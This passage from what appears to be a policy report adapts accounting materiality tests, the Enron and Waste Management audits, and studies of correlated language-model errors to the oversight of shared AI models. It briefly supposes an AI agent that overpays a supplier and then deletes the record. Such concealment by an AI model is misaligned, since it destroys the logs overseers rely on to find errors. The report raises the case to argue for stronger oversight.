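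*Ganino* is a good argument against relying on a percentage alone, because a company that knows the percentage can stay below it. But Turner's reply does not help an honest company that wants to know in advance whether an error is material. The complaint is much stronger for some factors than for others. Anyone with the accounts and the loan agreement can check whether a loss became a profit or whether the company broke the loan's terms, but somebody has to read the emails and question the managers to establish intent. A regulator of AI could publish a closed list of factors, most of them easy to check. That would be more predictable than the bulletin's open list, but it would miss any harm that nobody had thought to include.

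### Factors for AI uses

Most of the bulletin's factors have a rough counterpart in AI. The counterparts in the right-hand column below are this report's own, and no regulator or court has adopted them.

| An accounting error may be material if it… | An AI failure may be material if it… |
|---|---|
| turns a loss into a profit | reverses a yes-or-no decision, such as whether someone gets a loan |
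| affects compliance with regulations or loan terms | affects someone's legal rights, such as bail, asylum or a tenancy |
| hides a change in a trend | grows worse for one group while the average stays the same |
| conceals an unlawful transaction | stays hidden from the people who check the system |
| concerns a division that managers call important | occurs in a task for which the provider advertises the model |
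| raises managers' pay | benefits the people who decide whether to report it |
| is deliberate | happens after someone knowingly removes a safeguard |

Suppose a landlord uses a model to choose which 40 tenants to evict each year. A threshold based on volume would exclude this use, given the advertising agency's 73,000 requests, but the factor for legal rights would include it. That factor needs a limit because almost any use has some connection to the law. Even the shoe advertisement has to comply with consumer protection rules. One possible limit is to count only uses where the model's output determines the outcome or the person in charge nearly always follows it.

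Hidden failures can matter even when the damage is small. If an AI agent overpays a supplier by $50 and then deletes the record, the loss is trivial, but the deletion matters because the company can no longer trust the log it uses to find larger errors.

Removing a safeguard should prompt a closer look without settling the question of materiality, which is how SEC staff treat intent. If, to save money, the hospital stops nurses from reviewing the rankings, it presumably knew what the reviews were for. But people also remove safeguards for good reasons, as Anthropic does when it offers Mythos to approved security and biomedical organisations.

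One of the bulletin's factors, how precisely an item can be measured, would do harm if a regulator copied it directly. Accountants tolerate larger deviations in rough estimates, such as the cost of a future lawsuit, than in figures they can measure well, such as unpaid bills. The same rule for AI would give the most leeway to the harms people understand least, including the grid company's blackout. For AI, uncertainty about a severe harm is better treated as a reason for more checking.

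### Material to whom?

Securities law protects investors, so whether an injury is material can depend on how much it threatens a company's sales. In the Zicam case, customers lost their sense of smell, but the plaintiffs in the Supreme Court were shareholders, and the reports threatened the product that brought in most of the company's sales. If Zicam had earned a giant drug company 0.7% of its sales, the same injuries might have been immaterial to its investors. Likewise, a fault in a triage tool could be material to a start-up that sells nothing else and immaterial to Alphabet, even if it did patients the same harm.

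*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing AI oversight on materiality to investors. The SEC would explain which AI incidents are material and require listed companies to report those incidents promptly, as it has required for material cyberattacks since 2023. A company has four business days to report a cyberattack after deciding that it is material. Companies would also describe each year how they manage AI and which outside models they depend on.

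A meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results would trigger a report, for example if a model mispriced loans or a company lost access to a model that its product needs. A change to a model would not trigger a report by itself. The company would investigate unusual numbers, such as a jump in loan refusals, but those numbers alone would not determine whether a report was needed. SEC staff treat the 5% rule in a similar way.

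Strauss and colleagues found evidence that companies now report little of this. They collected 7,856 event reports that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model sorted most of them by tone and rated about two-thirds positive. Most reports covered business deals and other commercial news, and few mentioned safety. The researchers did not compare the filings with a list of incidents, so their study does not show how many material incidents companies left out. The earlier comparison by Allmendinger and colleagues used such a list and found large gaps.

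The proposal uses a test that courts and company lawyers already know, and it follows what AI does in practice instead of how much computation went into the model. But the reports would arrive after the harm, and many deployers would never have to file one, such as public hospitals, which have no shareholders. Strauss and colleagues also wanted to make it harder for large companies to avoid public reporting, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time. Anthropic has since made securities filings, which Fortune covered in November 2026. Strauss and colleagues accept that no disclosure rule will fix every AI risk.

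EU sustainability reporting also covers impact materiality. Under standards that the European Commission adopted in 2023, companies judge a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) and how hard it is to put right. For a harm that has not happened yet, they also consider how likely it is. A company must report a matter that is material either to investors or to the people affected. The EU has been narrowing these rules. In December 2025 its negotiators agreed to keep impact materiality but limit the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

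These criteria separate the hospital from the advertising agency without assigning a monetary value to either harm, because a missed heart attack is far more serious and harder to remedy than a false claim about a shoe. They are less helpful when they conflict, because the standards have no formula for weighing a serious harm to one person against a mild harm to thousands.

For possible violations of human rights, the EU standards put severity ahead of likelihood. The ranking then depends less on guesses such as the grid company's 1 in 10,000. But people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any use of AI, so a regulator would still need some evidence that the harm could happen.

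Medical law has a version of the materiality test for patients. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks, including any that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. A regulator could similarly ask whether a reasonable patient would want to know that no nurse had checked the triage tool's ranking. Someone having a heart attack in a waiting room is in no position to act on that information, so the regulator would have to decide for them whether to accept the risk.

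## How small risks add up when many uses share one model

A regulator who rates each use of a model separately may find that none of them is material, even if together they do a lot of harm. Auditors have the same problem with small errors. In a 1999 bulletin, SEC staff told companies to judge each error by itself first, and then to judge the total. Small errors can also build up over time. A company that leaves out $600,000 of costs every year stays below a $2 million threshold each time, but after four years its balance sheet may be wrong by $2.4 million.

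### Whether benefits can offset harms

The bulletin does not let a company offset a material error with another error in the opposite direction. Suppose a company invents $30 million of sales and $30 million of costs. Its profit is correct, but its accounts are still materially wrong because the sales figure makes the business look larger than it is.

A provider might make a similar argument about an AI model. Suppose one hospital's triage tool delays treatment for two heart patients a year, while another hospital uses the same model to read scans and finds 50 cancers that doctors had missed. The provider could point out that the model does far more good than harm. But the second hospital would still find the cancers if the first one fixed its triage tool, so the benefit is no reason to leave the tool unchecked. A ban on offsetting between uses therefore seems sensible in most cases. It is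 harder to defend when a single change to the model helps one use and harms another. For example, more cautious training might improve the triage but make the model flag so many healthy scans that doctors start to ignore it. Someone would then have to weigh the benefit to triage against the harm to scan reading.

A strict ban would do damage within a single use. Suppose nurses working alone misjudge ten heart patients a year and the tool misjudges four, including one whom a nurse would have judged correctly. Banning the tool because of that one patient would lead to six more misjudged patients a year. This problem does not arise for the bulletin, because an invented cost benefits no reader of the accounts. A regulator of AI could count benefits when deciding whether to allow a use, but not when deciding whether the use needs oversight.

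SEC staff also urge particular care when a company uses an error in an estimate to offset an error in something it can measure exactly. Weighing the harms of AI against its benefits would often involve this kind of offsetting. A hospital can count at least some of the patients it treated too late, but the number of cancers that doctors would have missed without the AI is an estimate, and it may come from the AI provider.

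### How auditors divide a threshold among subsidiaries

A corporate group publishes one set of accounts for all its subsidiaries, but different teams often audit different parts of the group, called *components*. Errors that the teams miss can add up across the group, so the international standard for group audits, IAASB's *ISA 600 (Revised)*, requires the group auditor to set a lower performance materiality for each component than for the group. These amounts should ordinarily be lower when the group's figures are spread over more components. A subsidiary that makes up most of the group can have an amount close to the group's own.

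The thresholds for a group's components may add up to more than the threshold for the whole group. Suppose a group has a $5 million threshold and five subsidiaries. The subsidiaries are unlikely to all contain the largest error their auditors could miss, and some errors will overstate profit while others understate it. Setting each subsidiary's threshold at only $1 million would require much more testing to guard against a coincidence that almost never happens.

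Stewart and Kinney (2013), in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, observed that the standards did not explain how to work out component materiality amounts and that auditors' methods varied. Their model uses what the group auditor knows about the group's structure and controls to find the most efficient set of amounts that still gives enough assurance overall. Their results suggest that group-wide controls and sensible subgroups of components matter most for an efficient audit.

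Steven Glover, Douglas Prawitt and two colleagues offered a simpler method in *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (Journal of Accountancy, 2008). In their example, a group has a $5 million materiality threshold and five subsidiaries of equal size. Each subsidiary's audit has a 5% chance of missing an error that is material for that subsidiary. If each subsidiary's threshold were also the full $5 million, the chance of at least one such miss would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

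To find a better amount, they work out how many of the five audits could plausibly fail at once. They accept a 2% risk for the group. The chance that more than one audit fails is 2.3%, slightly above that limit, but the chance that more than two fail is only 0.12%. So they plan for two failures and divide $5 million by two, which gives $2.5 million for each subsidiary and $12.5 million across all five. At the end of the audit, the group auditor still compares the total error from all five with $5 million. In 2013, the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, illustrated the method in its guidance on group audits.

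The method treats the five audits as independent, and Glover and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly account for errors that are systematic across subsidiaries. If one faulty accounting program caused the same error everywhere, so that the five audits all succeeded or all failed, there would be a 5% chance of missing $12.5 million or more. Glover and colleagues expect good group-wide controls to make such shared errors less likely. But when many companies build on one AI model, a shared fault is one of the main concerns.

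### How much correlation tightens the limits

Suppose *n* equally risky uses share a model, and the harm from each use varies from year to year around its average. Call the typical size of this variation the *spread*, *s* (statisticians call it the standard deviation). The *correlation*, *r*, measures how much two uses tend to have bad years together. It is 0 if the harm from one is unrelated to the harm from the other, and 1 if the two rise and fall in step. The regulator wants to keep the spread of the total harm within a limit, *M*.

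The square of the total's spread has one part for each use and another for each pair of uses that tend to go wrong together:

(spread of the total)² = n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²

Setting the total's spread equal to *M* and solving for *s* gives the largest spread that the regulator can allow each use:

limit for each use = M ÷ √(n + n(n − 1)r)

For 25 uses and an *M* of 100, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Limit for each use | Sum of the 25 limits | Spread of the total if every use has a limit of 20 |
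|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 271 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 139 | 361 |
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 500 |

A regulator who assumed that the uses were independent would set each limit at 20. That would be nearly twice as high as it should be if *r* were 0.1, and five times as high if *r* were 1. The error grows with the number of uses. With 1,000 uses, a correlation of 0.1 cuts the limit for each from 3.2 to 0.3. If the uses are independent, the sum of the limits grows indefinitely as uses are added, but at a correlation of 0.1 it never exceeds about 316.

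*M* measures how widely the yearly totals spread around their average, so a total can exceed the average by more than *M*. If the totals follow a bell curve, this will happen in about one year in six, so a cautious regulator would choose a smaller *M* and shrink all the limits in proportion. The formula could work for 25 triage tools, whose harm can be counted in heart patients treated late, but not for a mixture of triage tools and shoe advertisements, whose harms have no common unit.

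### Average harm adds up in full

The average harms from many uses of one model add up in full, whether or not the failures are correlated. Independence only reduces how much the total varies around its average. Suppose 25 companies use the same model, and each has a 1-in-100 chance every year of a failure that costs $1 million. Together they lose an average of $250,000 a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If the failures are independent, at least one company has a failure in about 22% of years, and three or more do in about one year in 500. If the companies always fail together, they have no failures in an average of 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 25 fail and lose $25 million.

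Accounting errors can be positive or negative, so independent errors partly cancel. Harms from AI do not, because treating one patient on time does not make up for treating another too late. A regulator would therefore need one limit on the expected total harm and another on how much the actual total could vary, and could relax only the second when harms from different uses are independent.

A joint failure can also do more harm than the same failures spread over several years. If one hospital's triage tool breaks down, ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but that does not help if every hospital in the city uses the same tool. But people are more likely to notice 25 failures in one week than a single failure, and the provider may be able to fix them all at once.

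### Why uses of one model go wrong together

The correlation *r* between two uses depends on the kind of failure. Occasional random slips at the hospital and the advertising agency are mostly unrelated, but a bad update, an outage or a newly discovered way to trick the model can affect both on the same day. For failures such as a sudden loss of access, *r* is close to 1. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a case in which Belo, a financial technology start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 of its accounts.

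Other flaws affect only some uses. A model that sometimes overlooks negations might read a note denying chest pain as a report of chest pain. The same flaw could mislead a bank that uses the model to sort complaints, but it would hardly matter to the advertising agency. Some flaws arise only where a deployer connects the model to its own software. Davis and colleagues think current testing neglects these flaws, and cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model while only 3% target the full system.

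So a regulator could not use a single *r* for every pair of uses. It might treat lost access as fully correlated, group the uses that are sensitive to the same flaw, and treat faults in a deployer's own software as nearly independent.

### Would a different model help?

Most research on shared AI errors tests different models on the same questions instead of following one model through different uses. It therefore cannot provide a value for *r* in the formula, but it helps show whether a regulator could reduce *r* by encouraging deployers to use different models.

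*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give about 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

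These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how strongly their failures are correlated. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong, and only one of those questions is the same for both. Chance alone predicts one shared failure, so the correlation is zero, but if they give the same wrong answer to that question, their agreement rate is 100%. If they instead fail on the same 10 questions but always choose different wrong answers, the agreement rate is zero and the correlation is 1.

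Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. For n models with average correlation r, Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent votes as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), which comes from the same algebra as the limits above. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

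A test of legal knowledge shows the same problem in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which model is right.

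Switching to another company's model may make errors less correlated without much reducing the number of joint failures. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how often two models accept the same false claim. That rate depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how correlated their errors are. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and at most 5% of the time. The study used 15 models from five families and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read a second way. A deployer who wants a second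 model to check the first should probably prioritize its accuracy over whether it comes from a different company.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether the models share flaws. Models may fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard, as two unrelated students would in an exam. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess correlation shrank a lot, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But when the models being compared are similar, a flaw they share can make a question look hard. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, and it appeared only as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether shared flaws or hard questions explained why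 the models failed together.

Joint failures do just as much total harm when they happen because the questions were hard, but the cause affects the remedy. If some patients are hard for every model to assess, buying a different model will not help them, and the hospital should send those patients to a nurse.

### When the same person loses every time

A total can also hide who bears the harm. If 20 employers each wrongly reject one applicant, the total is 20 wrong rejections whether they affect 20 different people or the same person each time. The 20 people can probably find work elsewhere, but the one person may end up with no job.

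*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure whether different systems tend to fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, we would expect all three to wrongly refuse the same 0.1% of applicants. If all three actually wrongly refuse 1%, the ratio is 10.

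In their experiments on three datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. They also built systems for different tasks from one shared general model, which is the closest of these experiments to the hospital and the advertising agency. Sharing a model did not always increase the ratio, and the way developers adapted the model to each task made a big difference. The models were much older and smaller than today's, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect is now. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports a similar pattern in systems already in use, and better models mostly did not remove it.

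Kim and colleagues used real résumés and job descriptions to simulate hiring with language models. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used one model for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews. Some of those applicants may be unsuitable for the job, so not every exclusion is an error.

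The result changed when Kim and colleagues also simulated who accepted which job. Each employer could hire only one person, so about the same number of people found work whichever models the employers used. When all employers shared a model, the people hired got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The employers did worse because they hired fewer of the best applicants.

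Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubting that sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that everyone will reject the same person. They conclude that the practice is less of a problem than critics suppose, though they accept that some objections have force. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which Raghavan co-wrote, argued that shared algorithms carry risks even when nothing unusual happens. The hiring simulation suggests that the effect of sharing depends on whether places are limited. Thirty employers with 30 jobs will hire 30 people whether or not they share an algorithm, but banks have no fixed number of loans to fill, so they can all refuse the same person.

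### Testing similar uses together

Sharing a model also has an advantage for oversight. Under ISA 600, a group auditor may test the records of several subsidiaries as one population if the transactions are alike, the risks are the same and the controls work consistently. The auditor can then often use the group's performance materiality instead of the lower amounts set for each subsidiary, because small errors can no longer go undetected in separate tests and add up.

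Hospitals could do the same. Fifty hospitals with the same triage tool could collect the 30,000 cases needed for a 0.01% limit in three days instead of 150, and each would have to check only 600 rankings. This works only if the hospitals use the tool in the same way. If ten stop having a nurse review the rankings, those ten need a separate test. A low average error rate can also hide a high rate at one hospital. If the other 49 made no errors, one could misjudge nearly 0.5% of its patients while the average stayed below 0.01%.

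Small errors can reveal a shared flaw if somebody collects them. ISA 600 requires component auditors to report any error above a set amount, which can be no higher than what would be clearly trivial for the whole group. They therefore pass on many errors that look unimportant locally, and similar errors in several subsidiaries may point to a control that is failing across the group. A hospital that sees the model confuse pounds with kilograms once might just correct the figure, but a regulator who received 40 such reports would suspect the model. No deployer can see the total, so the regulator or the provider would have to decide which failures deployers should report.

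A company might also try to avoid oversight by splitting one large use into many small ones. For groups with many small subsidiaries, the standard suggests choosing which ones to test somewhat unpredictably, because this can help uncover fraud. A regulator could likewise inspect a few small uses at random every year, and add up small uses that belong to the same company.

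## How well auditors and companies judge materiality

Auditors can ask a company to correct the errors they find but cannot force it to. They can still give a clean opinion if they judge the uncorrected errors immaterial. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, gave clean opinions to Enron and to the rubbish collector Waste Management in the 1990s after both companies declined to make corrections. Public documents describe how Andersen reached those decisions, and researchers have since studied many less famous decisions.

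### Enron and the choice of base

Enron's $51 million of uncorrected errors in 1997 came to almost half of its reported net income of $105 million. Its auditor, Andersen, accepted them, and Andersen's global head of auditing, C. E. Andrews, defended that decision before a U.S. Senate committee in December 2001, the month Enron went bankrupt. Andrews wrote in a statement printed in *Senate Hearing 107-724* that large one-off charges had depressed the 1997 profit. Andersen therefore compared the errors with "normalized" earnings, which leave such charges out, and found they were less than 8%. Andrews justified this by pointing to Enron's earlier net income of $453 million in 1994, $520 million in 1995 and $584 million in 1996.

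The $51 million in errors could be less than 8% of normalized earnings only if those earnings were above $637 million, which is more than Enron had earned in any of those years. The errors were 9.8% of the three-year average of $519 million. Andrews may have been using a pre-tax figure, which would be higher. But Andersen would have needed a base of more than $1 billion to get below the usual 5%.

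The mistake was in the choice of base, although normalizing profit can be reasonable after an unusual year. Enron reported a profit of $105 million for 1997, and many readers of its accounts would have wanted to know that Andersen's corrections would roughly halve it. Andrews agreed that auditors must also weigh qualitative factors, but explained only the numerical comparison.

Morrison (2004) offers a partial defence by treating the $51 million as partly a matter of timing, as Andrews did. Enron tended to record its auditor's corrections a year late, so the 1997 accounts already included some that belonged to 1996. Allowing for those would make the $51 million smaller, though Andrews did not say by how much.

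In 2000, Enron also recorded $172 million as an asset when it should have subtracted the amount from shareholders' equity. The error was about 1.5% of equity and less than a third of 1% of total assets, so it fell below the scope of Andersen's audit. In the first quarter of 2001, Enron made the same mistake with another $828 million, in quarterly accounts that Andersen did not audit. The first error was small, but the method that produced it could produce errors of any size. A regulator could similarly overlook a fault in a triage tool because it has misranked only three patients at one hospital, even though 50 more hospitals are about to buy the tool.

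Andersen also lacked information. In 1997 it checked whether a partnership called Chewco had enough money from outside investors to stay off Enron's books. The rule required 3%, and the $11.4 million Andersen saw from a bank was enough. Andersen did not see a separate agreement in which Enron had arranged cash collateral for half of that money. Andrews said Chewco accounted for about 80% of the later corrections to Enron's accounts involving such entities. A better threshold would not have revealed the agreement. An AI assessor has the same problem when it sees only the test results a provider chooses to share.

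### Waste Management and the errors left out of the total

Waste Management's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about errors in the company's accounts for years. The SEC's settlement order, *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), reports that the audit team had measured $128 million of errors by February 1994. Correcting them would have cut the company's 1993 income, before special items, by 12%. Andersen's manual required the team to consult senior partners about anything above 8%. The team did so, but the partners decided to give a clean opinion anyway.

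They reasoned that most of the $128 million dated from earlier years. They used the *roll-forward* method, which compares only the current year's errors with the current year's profit. The alternative, the *iron curtain* method, compares all the accumulated errors with that profit. In the earlier example of a company that leaves out $600,000 of costs every year, the error in the fourth year is $600,000 under the roll-forward method and $2.4 million under the iron curtain method. The iron curtain was the preferred method in Andersen's own manual, which described subtracting the errors waived in earlier years as "ordinarily not acceptable".

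Andersen then negotiated a list of "Action Steps", which Waste Management's finance chiefs signed. The company would write off the errors over time, typically five to seven years, and change some of its accounting practices. If errors worth 12% of a year's income are spread evenly over six years, each annual charge is worth only 2%. Each charge looks immaterial, but it records an old cost in the wrong year, and investors still don't know about the errors not yet written off.

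The $128 million was also incomplete. The team had noticed other improper practices but had not estimated the amounts involved, although auditing standards required it to. In one case, Andersen tested the effect of the company's treatment of interest on landfill construction by comparing two methods on a few unrepresentative landfills, then assumed that the result held for all 100 or more. Interest later accounted for $192 million of the corrections. The main failure at Waste Management was therefore in adding up the errors, because the partners judged a total that left out many they had reason to suspect.

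In 1995, the company made a one-time gain of $160 million by exchanging its stake in a subsidiary. It used the gain to cancel out $160 million of unrelated costs and old errors without telling investors. The audit partners recognised that this broke accounting rules but judged it immaterial. Offsetting the errors also brought the measured total below 8%, so the team no longer had to take them to the partners it had consulted in 1993 and 1994.

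| Year | Errors Andersen had measured | Share of income, before special items | Net income: reported → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $128 million | 12% | $453 million → $289 million |
| 1994 | $163 million | 11.7% | $784 million → $628 million |
| 1995 | $67 million | under 8% (13.9% without the offset) | $604 million → $340 million |
| 1996 | $105 million | 7.2% | $192 million → loss of $39 million |

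The errors are not directly comparable with the corrections, because the percentages use slightly different measures of income and the errors include some from earlier years. Still, the measured errors gave little idea of how bad the accounts were. In February 1998, Waste Management admitted that it had overstated its pretax earnings by $1.43 billion through 1996. The SEC found that Andersen knew its clean opinions were false or was reckless in not knowing. Andersen paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the finding, according to CNN Money's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001).

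Anyone overseeing AI should compare every version of a model with the original standard as well as with the version before it. Because providers update their models so often, it would be tempting to use the roll-forward method and make only the second comparison, but small increases in the failure rate can add up. Suppose a hospital will accept a failure rate of 0.01%, and each of six updates adds 0.003 percentage points. A reviewer using the roll-forward method would approve all six, although together they add 0.018 points, nearly twice what the hospital meant to accept in total.

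### What managers call immaterial

Enron and Waste Management are famous because they went badly wrong, so we can't learn much about ordinary practice from them. Acito and colleagues studied more typical cases by reading letters between companies and the SEC. When a company corrects an error it considers immaterial, SEC staff sometimes ask it to explain why, and later publish the correspondence. The researchers found 2,748 such corrections between 2009 and 2015. The SEC asked companies to explain 116 of them, and 108 of the explanations were usable.

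In about three-quarters of the 108 cases, the error had distorted earnings by at least 7.9% in one or more periods, and in about half, by at least 23.7%. The food company Sara Lee, for example, sent the SEC a 13-page defence of some errors, mostly in its taxes. The errors exceeded 5% of net income in several periods, but Sara Lee argued that they would not have changed a reasonable person's judgment, and the SEC asked nothing further.

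These figures make managers look more careless than they probably are. The sample includes only errors that managers had called immaterial, so it omits any large errors they judged material. The SEC also tended to ask about larger errors. And in about half of the periods in which an error exceeded 5% of profit, profit was unusually low or close to zero, so even a small error could pass that threshold.

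Enron made the same argument, and managers used it often. When Acito and colleagues compared the supposedly abnormal years with other years at the same company, they found 17 to 26% of these claims suspect. The SEC did not challenge any of them. It challenged about 16% of the explanations overall and explicitly disputed the size of the error in only 6.4% of cases.

Managers were more open than the partners at Waste Management had been. They usually disclosed the large percentages themselves, and 52% of their explanations covered all nine qualitative factors in the SEC's 1999 bulletin. In about 40% of the explanations, managers admitted that at least one factor pointed towards materiality but still concluded that the error was immaterial. The SEC was more likely to challenge a company that admitted this, which gives managers a reason not to admit it. The explanations may be more thorough than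 the original decisions, since managers could improve them after the SEC asked.

### Correcting old accounts quietly

Managers have a strong incentive to call an error immaterial, because material errors must be corrected more publicly. If an error is material, the company has to restate its accounts and file a notice warning investors not to rely on the old ones. If it is immaterial, the company can make a *revision*, which corrects the old figures in the next set of accounts without the warning, or a *catch-up adjustment*, which puts the whole correction into the current year and leaves the old figures unchanged.

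Revisions are easy to miss. Acito and colleagues checked ten revisions from each year and found that 83% of the companies had not labelled the changed figures in their main tables. A reader would have to read the footnote to learn that last year's profit had changed.

Managers and auditors also seem more lenient about errors in past years. When companies corrected errors through the current year's profit, the correction exceeded 5% of earnings in 12.6% of the years affected, compared with 25.9% when they revised earlier years. One possible reason is that investors have already made their decisions about those years, so the error seems less important. But an old error can still affect a trend, and a regulator who applied this reasoning to AI would be most lenient about the failures that had gone unnoticed longest.

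### What auditors do with the 5% rule

Researchers disagree about how much judgment auditors use. AASB, Australia's accounting standard setter, reports that companies and auditors apply materiality largely mechanically, by comparing an item with a percentage of assets or revenue. Choudhary and colleagues studied the actual thresholds from US audits and found that auditors did more than apply 5% of pretax profit. Auditors also considered revenue and assets, and weighted each measure according to factors such as the client's performance.

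The two findings are compatible if auditors apply a standard percentage but use judgment to choose the base, as happened at Enron. A regulator who wanted consistent decisions about AI would therefore need to specify what a failure rate is a percentage of. For example, a triage tool that misjudges five patients in 100,000 has a failure rate of 0.005%. But if only 1,000 of those patients were having a heart attack, and all five mistakes were among them, the failure rate for heart attack patients is 0.5%.

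### Judging a cyberattack within days

Auditors have weeks to decide whether an error is material, but under the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, a company may have to decide whether an attack is material while the hackers are still in its network. If it decides that the attack is material, it must report it within four business days of that decision, rather than of the attack's discovery. A company that took two months to decide could still meet the deadline, although the rule also forbids unreasonable delay in deciding.

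The rule added a heading for material attacks to Form 8-K, but several companies used it for attacks they had not found to be material. In January 2024, for example, Microsoft reported that state-backed hackers had broken into some employees' email accounts, including those of senior leaders. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who then led the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use a different heading on the form for attacks they had not found to be material. He worried that investors would otherwise mistake minor attacks for material ones.

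Companies that tended to play down accounting errors sometimes over-reported cyberattacks. Their incentives may explain the difference. Restating the accounts is embarrassing and can lead to lawsuits, so managers have reason to call an accounting error immaterial. A company that has been hacked may expect the news to leak anyway, and reporting early protects it from being accused of hiding the attack. If this is right, an AI regulator should expect the reporting rule to affect what companies call material. A rule that punished only late reports would encourage companies to report everything, while one that attached heavy duties to every report would encourage them to report very little.

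Banking associations have petitioned the SEC to repeal the reporting requirement. According to LexBlog's summary, they argue that public reports conflict with confidential ones meant to protect critical infrastructure, that the narrow exception for delaying a report interferes with police work, and that companies still struggle to tell mandatory reports from voluntary ones. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* notes that the 2023 rules also require companies to describe their cybersecurity every year.

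The SEC has been considering a larger role for companies' judgment. According to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*, the agency's July 2026 agenda scheduled a fall proposal to reform Regulation S-K, the main rulebook for what companies disclose outside their accounts. A few of the more than 100 public comments recommended letting companies leave out anything immaterial, even if a specific rule requires it. This would spare readers some useless detail, but it would also replace many fixed requirements with judgments like the ones Acito and colleagues studied.

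### Pressure, vague standards and honest disagreement

Client pressure is the most obvious explanation for Andersen's conduct at Waste Management. From the time the company went public until 1997, every one of its chief financial officers and chief accounting officers had previously worked as an auditor at Andersen. The company capped Andersen's audit fees but let it earn more from other work. Between 1991 and 1997, Andersen billed the company's headquarters $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, and a sister firm billed about $6 million more. Andersen considered these billings when it set the lead partner's pay. Vague standards cannot explain much here, because Andersen's staff had written down that several of the practices broke accounting rules.

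Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $25 million for the audit. Andrews denied that the fees had affected the firm's independence, but acknowledged that clients pay their auditors whatever the type of work. Banning consulting would therefore remove only part of the threat to auditors' independence.

Experience may not protect auditors against pressure from clients. In an experiment by Messier and Schmidt (2018), auditors decided what to do about errors, some of them under client pressure. The more experienced auditors were more likely to insist on a full correction when there was no pressure, but more likely to waive the errors when there was. Perhaps experienced auditors know how much it costs to lose a client, or are better at finding reasons to give way. If either is true, a regulator could not solve the problem by requiring AI assessors to have many years of experience.

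Pressure sways judgments of materiality more easily when the standards are vague. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* recounts that the FASB, the US accounting standard setter, rejected a general numerical rule because no formula could cover everything an experienced person would consider. Courts have nevertheless treated some errors as immaterial because they were small, using cut-offs from 1% to 10%. In one case, an appeals court held that a computer company's alleged $6.8 million overstatement was immaterial because it was 2% of assets. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told the U.S. House of Representatives that accounting was "much of an art" and that a company like Enron had no single correct profit figure.

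Berardino was partly right about complex estimates, but a fixed threshold of 5% of reported profit would have flagged both Enron's $51 million and Waste Management's $128 million. At a company that broke even, though, the same threshold would have made even trivial errors material. FindLaw describes a compromise in which regulators set thresholds for a few specific items. For example, SEC rules required companies to disclose details of any debt owed to them by an officer or major shareholder if it reached $20,000 or 1% of total assets. AI regulators could similarly set fixed thresholds where they most distrust the company's judgment, such as requiring a report whenever anyone turns off human review of a medical tool.

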